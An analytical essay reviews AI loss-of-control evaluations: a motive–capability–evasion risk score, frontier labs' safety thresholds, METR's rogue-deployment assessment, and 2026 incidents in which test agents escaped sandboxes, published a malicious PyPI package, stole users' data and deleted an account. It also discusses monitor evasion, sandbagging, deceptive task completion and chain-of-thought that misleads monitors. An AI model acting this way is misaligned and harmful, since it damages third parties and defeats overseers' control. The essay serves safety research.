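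*Propensity Inference* (2026), a preregistered study, collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models to measure how 12 features of a situation affect undesired behavior. It reports more confidence in the effects measured within single models than in the trends across capability levels. Developers need those trends to predict whether their next, more capable model will be more dangerous.

### Motive, capability and evasion

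Huang and colleagues combined tendencies and capabilities in a single score for the risk of losing control of an AI system. They drew on an idea from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control at the same time. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects.

| Factor | Aspects | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favoring AI over people, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) | Choosing between an AI system and an equally competent person |
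| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber skill, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Repairing faults in real software |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Finding out whether a computer system contains a monitor |

The researchers measure the aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. They average the results within each aspect and then within each factor, and multiply the three factors. Two models can reach the same score in different ways, as in this invented example:

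Model A: 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.072

Model B: 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.072

Model A is more capable and better at evasion, while model B has stronger misaligned motives. A developer might respond to A with better monitoring and to B with more training. A plain average would also give them similar scores, 0.43 and 0.42. But if model A had no misaligned motives, its average would still be 0.33, whereas the product would fall to zero.

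Multiplying the three factors is therefore right only if serious harm requires all of them. A model may cause harm without a misaligned motive, either because a user told it to or because it pursues a harmless task recklessly. The product also has no term for what a system has access to, such as the internet or a company's servers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on such external conditions instead, on the grounds that the role of capabilities and propensities is too poorly understood.

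The three behaviors that component research tries to predict are all inputs to this score. Situational awareness and deception are aspects of evasion, and a replication test makes up half of the autonomy score. The study therefore tests whether these behaviors predict a further outcome, not whether reasoning or metacognition predicts the behaviors.

### What the score predicted

To measure the outcome, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, or 400 cases. Depending on the scenario, an agent could extend its own abilities without permission, undermine a competing program, pursue a hidden aim, or work with other agents to get around restrictions. A case counts as a failure if the agent carries out the harmful act and a monitor, GPT-4.1, doesn't catch it.

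The overall scores of 13 models ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 and had a 0.84 correlation with the models' average failure rates. The researchers also paired each model's failure rate in each scenario with a score based on only the three aspects relevant to that scenario. The correlation was 0.57 across all 260 pairs and ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four scenario types.

A correlation of 0.84 means the score accounts for 71% of the variation, and one of 0.57 means 32%, so the score was much better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios a model would fail. Some of the difference is noise, because a failure rate from 20 cases is much less precise than one from 400.

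### Which components differed between models

Situational awareness averaged 0.71 across the models, but sandbagging averaged only 0.18 and sabotage 0.21. Models could usually recognize monitoring, but they differed mainly in whether they acted against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational awareness but rarely took steps to evade control, while Gemini 3 Pro did so much more often. A test of awareness alone would have missed this difference.

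However, the scenarios can't show how well situational awareness predicts failure, because none of the 20 has awareness as one of its three aspects. Eight scenarios use deception as their evasion aspect, and four each use sandbagging, persuasion and sabotage. Awareness affects only a model's overall score, as one of the five aspects that make up the evasion factor.

The models' scores for hazardous knowledge ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74, while their scores for autonomy and cyber skill varied much more. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model whose size is public, knew about as much about hazards as the others but was far worse at carrying out long tasks and cyberattacks. A test of what current models can carry out would therefore distinguish them better than a test of what they know about weapons.

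In the same study, turning on thinking mode raised the motive scores of three Qwen3.5 models by 18% to 33%, for example from 0.29 to 0.39 in the model with 122 billion parameters. If the other two factors stayed the same, the overall score would rise by the same percentage. But in smaller Qwen models, thinking mode had made no reliable difference to recognizing tests.

It isn't clear that the higher scores mean worse motives. All ten motive tests use questions and answers, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires apply to them. One curiosity test counts how often a model asks for clarification about ambiguous requests, a habit most users would welcome. Thinking had its largest effect on the preference for AI over people, which is harder to dismiss. But the scenarios didn't test whether the thinking versions also failed more often.

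### How much the 0.84 can support

A correlation from 13 models is imprecise. To find its 95% interval, statisticians convert it to a scale on which the error depends only on the number of models, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert the results back:

½ ln((1 + 0.84) / (1 − 0.84)) ≈ 1.22

1.22 ± 1.96 / √(13 − 3) ≈ 0.60 to 1.84

Converted back: about 0.54 to 0.95

The score would account for 29% of the variation in failure rates at the lower end of this interval and 90% at the upper end. The true uncertainty is larger because five of the 13 models are from the Qwen family and two more are from DeepSeek. Counting each developer's models as one would reduce the sample to eight and widen the interval to about 0.33 to 0.97. The relationship is probably positive, but its strength is very uncertain.

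Some of the scenarios also make failures hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues describe the agents as pursuing harmful aims autonomously, but their published examples include instructions to cause the harm. In one, the system prompt tells a security agent to keep dangerous software that the user wants it to destroy. An agent that keeps the software may simply be obedient, as Summerfield and colleagues argued about earlier tests of scheming. The failure rate then partly measures how readily a model follows harmful instructions, whatever its own motives are.

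The predictors and the outcome are also closely related. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list that the researchers use for scoring. The overlap is greatest for the sabotage tests, which require an agent to complete a risky task without the monitor noticing. That is almost the definition of a failure in the scenarios. This similarity helps the predictors forecast scenario results. Such forecasts can be useful, but they don't show how an agent will behave much later in different conditions.

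The researchers had good reason to use simulations. A real loss of control would become visible only after containment had failed, so nobody can safely use one as the outcome. They based the scenarios on behavior that earlier studies had documented, and they agree that the field needs more realistic simulations. However, they could still have chosen outcomes less similar to the tests.

### The missing comparison with capability

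The study's abstract states that capability alone cannot explain the risk. The paper and its appendices don't report how well capability alone would have predicted the failure rates, so readers can't tell how much the other two factors add. The researchers instead rely on the rankings, pointing out that the risk score no longer follows capability among the strongest models. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often.

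That pair is evidence that something besides capability matters, but it doesn't show how much. Suppose that capability alone had correlated 0.80 with the failure rates and 0.80 with the full score. The partial correlation between the full score and the failure rates, with capability held fixed, would be

(0.84 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.56

With 13 models, the 95% interval would run from −0.03 to 0.86, so the data would not clearly show that motive and evasion add anything. If capability had correlated only 0.50 with the failure rates, the partial correlation would be 0.85, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96, which would be strong evidence for the full score. Huang and colleagues have the capability scores and the failure rates, so they could calculate the actual partial correlation without running new tests.

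Comparisons within a single model help a little, because a model's general capability is the same in every scenario and so can't explain why it fails some more than others. Across the 20 scenarios, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7. But the researchers chose these examples as representative, and every model faced the same scenarios. For instance, sandbagging scores were low on average, so the four scenarios that involve sandbagging tend to have low predicted risk. If those scenarios were difficult for some other reason, the score would appear to predict failure rates in one model after another.

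### Changing motives in one model

An experiment on Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence that motives matter. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples for each motive on which it scored above 0.3 (self-preservation, favoring AI and sycophancy). Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Its average on five general benchmarks hardly changed (from 86.2 to 85.7), so a general capability score would have predicted almost no change in risk.

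Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring motive cut the failure rate to 28%. Fine-tuning on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered the benchmark average to 83.5. The component scores were therefore useful for deciding what to train on, though their value for forecasting remains uncertain.

The evasion scores were useful in a similar way. When the researchers told the monitor that this model was best at deception and persuasion, the original model's failure rate fell from 32% to 30%. Combining the better-informed monitor with the fine-tuning on three motives reduced it to 22%.

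People had checked the training examples for safety, so the fine-tuning may have worked by making the model more cautious in general rather than by weakening those three motives in particular. Training another copy on equally many safe answers to unrelated questions would distinguish these explanations. The fine-tuned model still failed a quarter of the cases under the ordinary monitor. Some of its motives may have survived the training, but prompts that ask for the harm could make even a model with no misaligned motives fail.

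## What frontier safety tests measure, and how they fared against the incidents of 2026

Organizations that test frontier models usually start from a harm, work out what a model would have to do to cause it, and build tests for those tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute did for replication. They don't usually score components such as reasoning or metacognition. In 2026, several models broke into real companies' computers during cybersecurity tests. These incidents allow a rare comparison of test results with what models did outside a simulation.

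### From a threat to a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had four capability thresholds as of July. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and another covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches that threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is autonomous and devious enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. These conditions depend partly on how an organization uses the system, so no test score could determine whether the system meets them all.

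The remaining threshold is for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Anthropic can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

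The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "high" level for self-improvement if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. The framework listed long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, without thresholds.

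Google DeepMind comes closest to naming a component, because it calls its misalignment levels "instrumental reasoning". But a model reaches the lower level only if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. The UK AI Security Institute tests other organizations' models and releases none of its own, so it reports success rates instead of tying safeguards to a threshold.

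An evaluation that starts from a threat can still produce a list of abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines abilities that a saboteur would need: opaque reasoning (reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's written output), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. None of these is a category in the human-based taxonomies.

### Means, motive and opportunity

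METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Akerman summarizes the report's three questions as means (what the agents could do), motive (what they tried to do) and opportunity (whether their attempts would succeed against safeguards). The main threat the report considered was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence on each question.

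METR assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries.

METR relied mainly on real incidents to assess motive, rating them by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it tried to hide. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

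In one test of opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models plan in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR thinks the same attack would be very hard for them.

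METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model couldn't have hidden them, and that it couldn't carry out complex plans without monitors noticing. Anthropic then rated eight routes to catastrophe. Widespread sandbagging on safety research would take many simple actions, and monitoring was a weak defense against it, so Anthropic relied mostly on the model's lack of inclination to sandbag. Escaping and operating independently would take a few difficult actions, so limits on the model's ability mattered more. Capability scores are therefore least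 reassuring about sabotage that requires little skill.

Some of the evidence about ability was weak. When instructed to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time, but the test had no human baseline. The model had also saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, scoring too high for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

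### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how an OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

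Anthropic examined its four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
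- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighboring system. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It went on to break into a third party's machine.

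Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. It blamed the open connection, but also the models' biased reasoning, which led them to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

The connection can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which the same model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

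### Which abilities failed

Mythos 5 treated a real situation as a test and behaved badly in it, which is nearly the reverse of what testers usually fear from evaluation awareness. It was able to tell the difference. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. The gap is somewhat inflated because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model often didn't discuss whether the evidence was real. But for 72% of its actions, it described the evidence as part of a simulation.

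Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well for situational awareness on a test with questions about one clue at a time. It failed to use that ability over a long task, after it had settled on an explanation and a plan. In Google DeepMind's taxonomy, this looks more like a failure of metacognition or executive functions than of perception.

Even so, a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added signs that the system was real. The model then remarked that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45%. Telling it explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The model apparently needed to be nearly certain that the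 system was real before it would stop, which is a tendency as much as an error of judgment.

Mythos 5 also tended to continue what it was already doing. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Claude Haiku had shown the same tendency harmlessly in Turn Bench, where it kept building its farm after recognizing that the farm was a mistake.

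Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real. It assumed that the exercise's organizers had arranged for the company to take part, and almost never questioned this. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business made no difference, and the model still engaged the site in about two-thirds of replays. A banner forbidding access cut that to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model would have avoided this attack if it had checked for permission, but not if it had only been better at recognizing real systems.

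Circumstances also affected the research model's behavior. Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, and gave it a working way to abandon the impossible task without penalty. The model abandoned the task in every replay.

### What earlier tests had flagged

Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults. In February, it reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission and had aggressively collected authentication tokens during internal use. It judged that such overeagerness was unlikely to contribute to any of its eight routes to catastrophe. An early version of the same model had already broken into outside systems in January, but nobody had noticed yet. The break-in shows that the tests had detected the tendency but not how far it could go. It doesn't refute Anthropic's judgment, because it was not a catastrophe.

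METR's May account of agents' motives was closer to what the incidents later showed. METR described agents that overstep to finish hard tasks, with no sign of a longer-term plan. It based this more on earlier incidents than on benchmarks, which suggests that records of real use can be a better guide to agents' tendencies than tests designed to measure them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In April, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August, it cited the incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model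 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic has since built simulations of the situations missing from the tests. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted targets. In another, a model doing ordinary technical work can't finish without going outside its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
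| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

General capability would have predicted these results poorly. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the set, did much less harm than Mythos 5. But a single recklessness score might not predict them much better, since the two columns have a Spearman correlation of exactly zero, although with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.70. Anthropic also warns that its automated auditor affects the ranking. In the hacking exercise, the models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was at least partly fake.

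A score for biased reasoning would also have been misleading. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on Anthropic's ten-point scale (lower is better), slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, yet it took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.7. Biased reasoning may have contributed to the PyPI incident, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the other two models.

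Training evidently affects this tendency. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic removed some exercises that teach models to accept failure, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake.

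### Reasoning without visible steps

METR and Anthropic based their reassurances partly on the models' need to write down complicated plans. METR found that the most capable models at the four companies couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well, so the exact wording contained no hidden information that helped it. Meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, did improve the model's results slightly, which suggests that it could do some limited reasoning without writing it out.

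A taxonomy that scores only whether a model reaches the right answer does not distinguish hidden reasoning from written reasoning, although a monitor can read only the written kind.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's talk of a simulation misled it. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the research model, where the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions and their results.

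### Two ways to choose a test

The best argument for threat-based testing is that it doesn't require a theory of which ability causes the harm. For example, Anthropic tested models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, making the hacking easy so that the result would depend on willingness instead of skill. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A tester can act on that difference without knowing how any of these models would score on reasoning or metacognition.

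This approach can only test situations that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's simulations reproduce Mythos 5's behavior well, but Anthropic built them after the incident.

The case for component tests is strongest here, because a harmless task might reveal a weak ability before anyone has imagined the dangerous task. Testers could give a model a long puzzle in which the clues gradually contradict an early assumption, then compare its conclusions with its verdicts on each clue alone. A large gap, like the one between 79% and 1%, would be a warning about any long task with ambiguous evidence. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also included plans for better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

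So far, though, the harmless versions have not given a reliable warning. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, in 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes late in training and 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's. Anyone relying on those rates would have expected Mythos 5 to be slightly safer. The comparison is rough because the training tasks differed between models, and a puzzle designed for the purpose might give a better warning. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers could replay its decision points with many models and check whether those that revise their beliefs in a puzzle also stop.
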